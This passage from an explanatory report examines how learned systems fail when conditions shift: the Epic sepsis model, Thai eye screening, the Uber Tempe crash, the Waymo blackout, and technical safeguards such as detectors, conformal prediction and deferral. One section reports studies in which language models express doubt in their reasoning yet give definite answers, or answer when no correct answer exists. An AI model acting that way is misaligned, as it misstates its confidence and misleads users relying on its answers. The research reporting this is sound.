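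In the hospital validation, Epic's sepsis model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC measures accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that, with alerts set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), so only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. In 183 of the flagged stays, or one in 38, the patient had sepsis and doctors had not given antibiotics in good time. These are the patients an alert could have helped most.

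The failure came partly from the label, because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals record to get paid. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone are imprecise and don't capture what matters to patients or hospitals. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Because the two sides defined and timed sepsis differently, the gap between their figures doesn't measure distribution shift alone. Michigan's patients may have differed from those in Epic's data, but some of the gap would probably have appeared even with similar patients.

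The model also used antibiotics as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely reasons for its poor performance. A doctor usually orders antibiotics because she already suspects an infection. If her order raises the score, the model looks accurate on old records, but the score only reflects her own suspicion. The order is the same kind of shortcut as the surgical ink around suspicious moles.

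### What the second version changed

Epic released a new version in 2022. It dealt with the earlier criticisms of the method, and a hospital could adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. For each one, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed:

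| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86, so this time the results supported the developer's figures, and two of the four systems exceeded them. But the thresholds differed widely. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would have faced many more alerts at Michigan's threshold of 14.

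Epic itself set the limit behind the last row of the table. Scores in a patient's first hour are too variable to use without a complete blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result came back. At Michigan, a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw blood and run the test, so the limit excludes a much larger share of cases at some hospitals than at others.

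The old model kept running in the background, so the two versions could be compared directly on the same patients. The new version did better at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, and its highest AUC was slightly above the new version's lowest. A result from one hospital, including the 2021 result from Michigan, is therefore a weak guide to how a model will perform at another. The new version did worst at the two health systems that consisted only of large referral centres, where patients have more complicated conditions and sepsis more often begins after admission.

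These figures may overstate the new version's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing the rate of sepsis before and after the switch, and found no significant change. All four systems had already used alerts from the old model, so the new one was less likely to change doctors' habits. The study could not count patients who had sepsis but never received treatment for it, and it was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

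An AUC for a whole hospital stay also makes the model look better than it does to the nurses who use it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the same new version and found an AUC of 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction. The per-stay figure measures how well the model identifies patients who will have sepsis at some point, but a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient is becoming septic now. By that standard, the model produced roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for, say, eight hours after the first, which reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

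By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### The same alert in the first weeks of the pandemic

The University of Michigan switched off the original model's alerts in April 2020, more than a year before that study appeared. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives this case as an example of a model failing when its patients change. Before the pandemic, fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Covid-19 also causes fever, so fever now indicated bacterial sepsis less often, a change known as concept shift. The model had learned the old relation and began to raise spurious alarms.

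Nurses were the first to report that there were too many alerts. The hospital's committee for overseeing clinical AI decided to stop the alerts three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They compared the third week before each system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations and sent the healthier patients home, so this share could have risen without any increase in alerts. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

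The nurses were therefore right about the volume of alerts. It is less certain that the extra alerts were wrong, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy and many of the new patients were desperately ill. They point out that even correct alerts might not have helped, since hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues' explanation is plausible, and one of them chaired the committee that made the decision, but the counts would look much the same if the model had been correctly flagging a wave of very sick people.

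The nursing students in the Ohio State experiment did not reliably recognise a misleading prediction about an individual patient. Nurses at Michigan could notice a problem without doing so, because they could see that the total number of alerts had changed. The Michigan validation, which used data from before the pandemic, found that the model was already missing two-thirds of sepsis cases. A missed case produces no alert, so nothing prompts a nurse to complain, and the hospital could find those cases only by going back through its records.

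Finlayson and colleagues also list less dramatic causes of shift, such as a new scanner, a merger with a rural practice or an update to the records software. They note that hospitals recorded sepsis more often after American insurers began to pay for it differently than for other conditions. The predictions of a model trained on billing codes could therefore match the recorded diagnoses less well, even if the patients had not changed.

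### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients to screen and around 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images away to be read, which can take up to ten weeks. Google developed a deep-learning system that could in principle give an answer in under ten minutes.

The system had done well on stored photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all gradable, meaning clear enough to assess. A clinic can't limit itself to gradable images, though doing so is reasonable when testing how well a system reads them. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients' photographs are too dark or blurred to grade and the system reads 95% of the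 rest correctly. Only 76 patients get a correct answer that day. The 20 with unusable photographs need a second photograph or a trip to a specialist, yet the system would still score 95% in a test on gradable images.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that social and environmental conditions there affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. The developers had wrongly assumed that clinics would supply the same sort of images and follow the same sort of routine as they had expected in the laboratory. Google, the developer, identified these problems itself. Its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the fieldwork as a partnership with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health, in the provinces of Pathum Thani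 and Chiang Mai.

The system still read eyes accurately in Thai clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a study within the national programme from December 2018 to March 2020. The system gave readings and referral advice during screening. The analysis included 7,651 of the 7,940 patients considered. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, judged against retina specialists. An ungradable photograph was one of the grounds for referral, so poor images stayed in the count and added to the specialists' work. In all, 31.5% of patients received a referral.

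This is good evidence of successful transfer, because the patients came from ordinary screening and the researchers followed them as they arrived. But a regional specialist also read every image as a safety measure, so the result applies to a service with a full second reading, which a country with 200 specialists can hardly provide for everyone. The result is also compatible with the findings of Beede and colleagues, since a system can read photographs correctly and still fit badly into a nurse's working day.

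### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road, away from any crossing. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

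| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
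| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car's sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, although a few successive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road. It then treated her as a new object with no history of movement, and predicted that the object would either stay where it was or travel along its lane like other traffic.

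Uber had limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph can stop in about 42 metres, a distance it covers in a little over two seconds at that speed. There was therefore still time to stop 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that what it had classified as a bicycle would remain in the next lane, but not at 1.2 seconds, when it detected the danger.

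The software then delayed braking for one second, as it was designed to do in an emergency, to allow time for it to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake at the full permitted rate only if that would prevent the collision. Full braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

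Uber's software didn't provide for people stepping out away from crossings, but the company knew that this happened and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with it. Operators had instructions to watch the road with their hands near the wheel, and their training covered such pedestrians. They told investigators that they routinely met them.

The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console six seconds before impact and kept looking there for five seconds. Records show a television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The road was lit and nothing blocked her view of the woman. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

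The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The car had taken her round the same route 73 times, and the board called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance in people who supervise a machine that usually works. That explanation seems likely, though one crash cannot show whether she would have watched her phone in an ordinary car. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones. But managers rarely checked the recordings, usually after someone had reported a problem, so nobody knows what share of operators broke the rule.

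Uber had removed two other safeguards. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee rode in the passenger seat, but Uber then moved to one person per car so that it could run more cars. Its engineers had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while their own system drove, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its braking system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

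The crash happened within the operational design domain. The car was on a route Uber had mapped, in dry weather, at a permitted speed. The company's list of conditions covered roads, speed and weather, but not how people behave on the road.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, restored the Volvo's braking and put the second employee back. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation shows that Uber had repaired the known fault, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual road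 user, because the engineers already knew the situation they were testing.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis also relied on people during the December 2025 blackout, when remote workers answered the cars' requests for confirmation.

At a hearing on 9 January 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission asked how many Waymo cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets. He did say that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

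Three weeks later the company published figures after all, in its written answers to the regulator. Waymo (2026) stated that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty with them for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

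During those eleven hours, the fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not go on without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at most 63 cases, staff had to fetch the car.

The total is nearly two stops per car, but it is difficult to interpret. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that only a manual review of each stop could confirm whether the car needed help. Waymo did not include a comparison with an ordinary Saturday, which would show how many stops were due to the blackout. The stops also can't be compared with the 7,000 dark signals that the cars crossed successfully, because a car that waited three minutes for a reply and then drove on may appear in both counts.

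Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved one of its cars themselves. Its cars may have got in the way more often than that, since a fire engine can lose time behind a stalled car that nobody moves. At the time of the January hearing, the city was collecting its own information on the matter.

Waymo has since added an internal alarm that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. This removes some of the human checking in the conditions for which Waymo introduced it. That may be right, given how many signals the cars crossed without trouble, but it makes the outcome depend more on the software's decisions at each junction.

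The people meant to step in when the cars needed help failed for opposite reasons in the two cases. The Tempe operator had almost nothing to do for long periods and stopped paying attention, while the remote workers in San Francisco had too much to do at once. A second person in each car would not have reduced the backlog of requests in San Francisco, and a faster way of answering requests would not have kept the Tempe operator watching the road.

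### Which cases get into the record

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The safety board investigated one trip in detail because someone died. Since investigators looked at this route only because of the death, one death in 50,000 trips is not a fair estimate of the fatality rate. A fair estimate would also have to include Uber's testing on four other routes in the area and in several other cities, as well as driving by companies that had no fatal crash.

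Published validations can mislead in the same way. Suppose 110 hospitals use a model that works well at 100 and badly at 10. If every hospital with a bad result publishes it but only 10 of the other 100 publish theirs, half of the published studies will report failure, although the model fails at only 9% of the hospitals.

Selection can also make the record look too good. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients. The four health systems in their study had tuned the model beforehand and had researchers who could check it. Hospitals without such staff may well get worse results and are the least likely to detect them.

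The blackout should be weighed against Waymo's ordinary service of tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California. In its account of the power cut, Waymo claimed more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety. The mileage is substantial, but the account does not include the number of crashes over those miles or a comparison with human drivers on similar roads, and both are needed to judge the safety claim. Even with those figures, 100 million miles would support a comparison of minor crashes much better than one of deaths, because American drivers kill roughly one person over that distance.

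A low crash rate would not show that the cars can handle a blackout either, since a car that blocks a street without hitting anything doesn't count as a crash. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, who argued that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules, because its cars had coped with the vast majority of dark traffic signals. Even if they did, Koopman's demand seems reasonable, because millions of miles driven on ordinary days provide little evidence of how the cars would perform when the power, the phone network and some of the roads fail together.

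## Trials of technical safeguards

Uber and Waymo relied on people to deal with situations their software could not handle. Researchers have also tried to make the software cope with changed conditions by itself, or at least detect them and alert someone who can help.

### Training for unseen settings

Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several settings, called domains, so that it will work in one it wasn't trained on. To test a method, researchers leave one domain out of training and score the model on it. They might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test on pencil sketches. The methods differ in what they assume will stay the same from one domain to the next. Invariant risk minimisation, the causal approach described earlier, is one such method.

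*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight specialised methods for handling domains unseen in training with ordinary training, which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. Every method got the same number of tuning attempts on seven image data sets, and 45,900 networks were trained in all. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. On four data sets, ordinary training beat the best results published by other researchers for specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to their larger network, careful tuning and use of altered copies of the training images. Earlier papers may therefore have compared new methods with a weak version of ordinary training.

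Tuning is difficult because developers have to choose a method's settings without any cases from the new domain. On an artificial set of coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the researchers chose the settings using the training domains. When they used labelled cases from the new domain instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%. The method could help with this problem, but a developer would have needed those labelled cases to find the right settings.

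Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar comparison for models that combine several kinds of data, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. This fits their results on judging the sentiment of video clips, where the best method scored 66.6% and ordinary training 65.6%. It fits less well for diagnosing motor faults, where the scores were 78.2% and 69.9%. But one of the leading methods on kitchen videos came last on the motors, so a developer with a new task would not know which to choose.

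The motor data also shows how much the specialised methods could still improve. A comparison model trained on the new operating conditions was right 99.9% of the time, so the cases were not especially hard. Yet in one of the four conditions, the best specialised method scored only 51%.

Some published gains shrink when other researchers repeat the work. The method IB-ERM had a published score of 56.4% on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar places. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports a rerun in which IB-ERM scored 50.3%, against 49.0% for ordinary training. The paper proposes a rival method, so its result calls for some caution, but the six-point difference between the two IB-ERM scores is larger than most of the gains that researchers claim.

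Training on very broad data has since changed what these tests measure. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the standard data sets no longer challenge large models such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, possibly because those models have already trained on similar pictures. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested a method that uses a description of each image's style, and found that it helped mid-sized models but made little difference to the largest. Collecting broader data thus seems to work better than most special training methods, though partly because the training data then includes sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to label a few of them.

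### Detecting unfamiliar cases

A detector leaves the model as it is and tries to pick out the cases the model should not decide. It gives each case x a score S(x) for how unusual it looks and compares the score with a threshold λ:

if S(x) ≥ λ, refer the case to a person; otherwise use the model's answer

The simplest score is the model's lack of confidence, which is one minus the highest probability it gives to any answer. Lowering the threshold for this score catches more unfamiliar cases but also refers more of the familiar ones.

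Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why confidence misleads. Imagine a classifier that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. It computes a number a for "truck" and b for "car", and converts them into a probability:

P(truck) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A classifier that chooses between "car" and "truck" cannot answer "neither" when shown a dog, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. If some feature of the dog is more common in trucks, the score for truck might exceed the score for car by 3, and the classifier will report a truck with 95% confidence. Conversely, a classifier can be unsure about a photograph that closely resembles its training data, for example when the photograph contains two familiar objects and either could be named.

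Li and colleagues tested confidence scores on 14 image classifiers, setting each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too.

Other detectors ignore the network's answer and measure how far its internal representation of a case lies from those of the training cases. This fails when the network represents a new case the same way as a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used such a detector to pick out dogs. Its AUC was 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training had only required the network to tell cats from vehicles, so it did not have to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

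Sometimes a model's representation distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but the detector misses the difference. *MOOD* (2026) examines this with models that predict the properties of materials. For each task, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar materials. In some tasks, the probe separated the two with an AUC of 0.7 to 1.0, while one of the best detectors stayed near 0.5 or 0.6. In others, the probe also did little better than guessing. A better detector could help only in tasks where the probe succeeds; in the rest, the developer has to change the model's representation.

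*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods. On ImageNet, a detector called ASH achieved an AUC of 0.96 for "far" images, such as close-ups of textures, and 0.78 for "near" ones. This gap is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far, which was by how difficult they were for detectors. On smaller data sets, which the researchers sorted by content, the gap was often smaller. For a classifier of 100 kinds of object, the plain confidence score did slightly better on near cases (0.80) than on far ones (0.78). ASH did worse than plain confidence on a data set with ten kinds of object. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence that a detector will suit a different model.

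Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a working detector appear to fail. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one set of supposedly unfamiliar images included a class the model had trained on. The detector's AUC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 once the researchers corrected the error.

Developers can try to train a model to recognize unfamiliar cases, but they have to choose the examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then put bottles and cans in the "anything else" category, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Another approach trains the model to have low confidence in its predictions on a large collection of odd images. When Li and colleagues tested this approach, it lowered accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than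 10%.

They conclude that a classifier trained only on familiar cases is the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar ones. This goes a little far, because an AUC of 0.96 on very different images would be useful to a clinic that sometimes receives a scan of the wrong body part. But their argument does apply to unfamiliar images that resemble the training images, where a wrong answer is also harder for a person to notice. A detector also measures unfamiliarity rather than error, so it might flag every image from a new scanner even if the model classifies them correctly.

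### Calibration and conformal prediction

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its predictions match how often they are correct, so that predictions given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. Developers often calibrate a model by temperature scaling, which divides its internal scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. A drop in a calibrated model's confidence could alert users to a shift in the data.

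In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model's confidence still matches its accuracy when the data differ from its training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images and under mild distortion, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew considerably as the distortion increased. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, performed best under strong distortion, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. In a separate test, a model trained on handwritten digits was given images that weren't digits, and most methods still produced confident answers.

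These networks are small by current standards, and artificial blur is only one kind of shift. Ensembles still look like a worthwhile precaution for a developer who has the resources to run several models. But they depend on the models giving different predictions for unfamiliar cases, and Li and colleagues point out that as the amount of familiar training data grows, the predictions become more alike on all cases, including those absent from the training data.

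Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee. Instead of a single answer, it produces a range or set of answers that will contain the truth in, say, 90% of cases. For the model that predicts braking distance from speed, the developer sets aside 99 stops that the model did not train on, measures how far each prediction was from the true distance, and sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 2 m, every later prediction gets a margin of 2 m either way. At 20 m/s, where the model predicts 29 m, the range is 27 to 31 m.

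The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that the new stop and the 99 earlier ones were equally likely to have come in any order. The prediction error for the new stop is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, however bad, because a worse model gets wider ranges. But the guarantee does not cover a stop on ice when the 99 earlier stops were on dry roads, because they are not exchangeable. The car needs 204 m to stop on the ice, while the predicted range is still 27 to 31 m.

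Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee applies only on average across cases. If 5% of stops are on ice and the model gets every one badly wrong, the ranges can still contain 90% of the true distances, because the icy stops all fall within the other 10%.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects conformal prediction for a known shift in the inputs. It weights each set-aside case by how common such cases are in use divided by how common they were before, the same ratio developers use to reweight training data. The method also weights the new case and, because its error is not yet known, treats that error as infinite, as the formula in *JAWS* (2022) shows.

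Suppose the developer recorded friction for 200 set-aside stops, one of which was on ice, and a fifth of winter journeys are on ice. An icy stop then has a weight of 40, which is a sixth of the total once the new stop is included. The range has to cover 90% of the weight, but measured errors account for only five-sixths of it, so the range has no upper limit. That is useless for planning, but it is a good warning to the driver that the data can't support a figure.

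The repair requires the developer to know how the inputs have shifted. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) states that the standard version also requires the relation between inputs and outcome to stay the same and the new distribution not to depend on the training data. If the data do not include friction, the method cannot distinguish icy stops from dry ones, so it gives every stop a weight of 1 and returns the original range.

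Another approach adjusts the ranges as outcomes arrive. *Robust Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift via Physics-Informed Structural Causal Model* (2024) describes a method by Gibbs and Candès that tracks how often recent ranges missed the true value and adjusts the target coverage. If ranges meant to cover 90% of cases have lately covered only 80%, the next ones become wider. The method does not require knowing how the data have shifted. It suits weather forecasts, which forecasters can check the next day, but is a poor fit for braking, where the first miss may cause a crash.

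### Deferring to an expert

Learning to defer trains a model together with a rule for handing cases to a particular expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, designed a training method for this that takes account of the expert's abilities as well as the model's. If c is the cost of the expert's time, measured on the same scale as errors, the ideal rule defers case x when

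P(expert wrong | x) + c < P(model wrong | x)

Suppose c, the penalty for deferring to the radiologist, is 0.10. On a clear X-ray with an unusual fracture, the model has a 20% chance of being wrong and the radiologist has a 5% chance. The rule defers because 0.05 + 0.10 is less than 0.20. On a badly blurred X-ray, both have a 40% chance of being wrong, so the rule keeps the case because deferring would add the penalty without improving accuracy. A confidence threshold set between the model's confidence levels on the two X-rays would refer the blurred one and keep the fracture.

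The rule learns these probabilities from past cases that both the model and the expert have judged. A shift can change either probability. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most earlier work assumes the expert's reliability is constant, although people get tired. Their method also uses the expert's recent record to decide whether to defer. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, it adapted to changes in the expert's reliability better than earlier methods.

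The cost c can also change. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with limited capacity, for whom c rises when they are already busy. If c rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the model keeps the unusual fracture under the rule instead of referring it. The paper's system learns its rule during use from the cases it refers. It gets no human feedback on the cases it keeps, so a shift that makes the model confidently wrong could go unnoticed.

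### Whether language models decline when they should

A language model can decline to answer by saying that it doesn't know or that the question lacks some detail. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as posed. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't stated.

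Larger models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made models more accurate on answerable questions but reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers in training encourages this. For one group of questions, the right answer had changed since the model was trained, which is close to concept shift. On these, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to abstain less.

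The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still have trouble. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) describes a test of image-reading models as robot controllers, using 6,069 picture-and-instruction pairs. When the instruction mentioned an object that was not in the picture, the models declined 41.3% of the time. When the instruction could refer to more than one object, they declined only 2.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models declined less often with more reasoning effort.

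*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports on eight recent models answering multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the choices, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and significantly for only two models. The models evidently differ much more in how readily they abstain overall than in how well they detect that the answer is missing. However, a model that has little knowledge of the Arctic has good reason to abstain in both versions, which may partly explain the small difference.

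Developers can make a model abstain more, but it may then decline questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested three models given extra training in abstention. These models declined more of the unanswerable questions but also attempted fewer of the answerable ones, so they did no better than other models with the same balance between the two. Their extra training was for somewhat different tasks, so the study tested whether that training carries over to new ones.

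Prompt instructions can also increase abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues did this by describing the situations in which a model should not answer. But the wording matters a good deal. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told GPT-4o to abstain unless its confidence exceeded a stated level. At a level of 100%, it should have abstained nearly every time, but only 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction produced abstention rates above 80%.

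A bare "I don't know" leaves the user to work out what to do next. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that gives this response both to questions that nobody could answer as posed and to questions that are too hard for it. A dog owner who left out the dog's weight needs to be told that it is missing, while someone with a very hard mathematics problem needs to take it to a mathematician.

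### What happens to the referred cases

A small calculation shows what a detector does for a service and for the people behind it. Of 1,000 cases, 50 are unfamiliar. The model is wrong on 5% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, which makes 47.5 + 25 = 72.5 errors. A detector flags 10% of the familiar cases and 80% of the unfamiliar ones, so it sends 95 + 40 = 135 cases to people. Among the cases that stay with the model, the expected number of errors is

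855 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.5 = 47.75

This assumes that, within each group, the detector is equally likely to flag right and wrong answers. Now let conditions shift so that 400 of the 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, with the same model and detector:

| | 50 unfamiliar cases | 400 unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors with no detector | 72.5 | 230 |
| Cases sent to people | 135 | 380 |
| Errors among cases not sent | 47.75 | 67 |

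The detector is far more useful after the shift, but the number of cases sent to people nearly triples, to 380. If the service has enough staff to review only 135 and lets the model decide the other 245, chosen at random from the flagged cases, the model makes about 105 errors that human review would have prevented, and the total rises from 67 to 172. If the cases wait instead, a backlog forms like the one in the San Francisco power cut. Raising the threshold would shorten the queue by leaving more unfamiliar cases to the model.

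The table also leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. Before the shift, the model would have got about 25 of the 135 referred cases wrong, so referral reduces errors only if reviewers get fewer than 18% of those cases wrong. At 20% they would make 27 errors, slightly more than the model. Their usual error rate is a poor guide, because a working detector sends them unusually difficult cases. In the experiment on pretrial release, people did only slightly better than guessing on unfamiliar defendants. If reviewers see the model's answer beside the case, they may also follow it, as the nursing students did.

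Most trials of technical safeguards don't measure the effect on the people who work with the systems. Researchers score detectors by AUC, conformal ranges by coverage and language models by how often they decline to answer, and the trial ends before any case is handed to a person. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the early methods for learning to defer derived their rules from a fixed set of labelled cases. Judgements recorded in advance can't show how an expert would cope with a growing queue or respond to the model's answer.

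Combining safeguards helps less if they rely on the same assumption. Suppose a developer trains the speed-only braking model on dry roads in ten countries and adds every protection described here. On ice, the protections would all fail because the recorded speeds look ordinary. A sensor that detected wheel slip would help more than another detector that uses only speed.

To come closest to a full test, researchers would give reviewers the referred cases at the rate they would arrive during a shift, with the usual time limits, and count the errors in the referred and unreferred cases together. They could then compare the total with the number of errors that the model alone, or the reviewers alone, would have made on the same cases.

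## Engineering practice and rules for deployment under changing conditions

An organisation that uses a learned system (the "deployer" in European law) often can't change the model, but it can decide where to use the system, who works with it, what to measure and when to switch it off. Much of the advice for learned systems comes from engineers of aircraft controls and nuclear plants, who have long made such decisions.

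### Listing the assumptions and setting the domain

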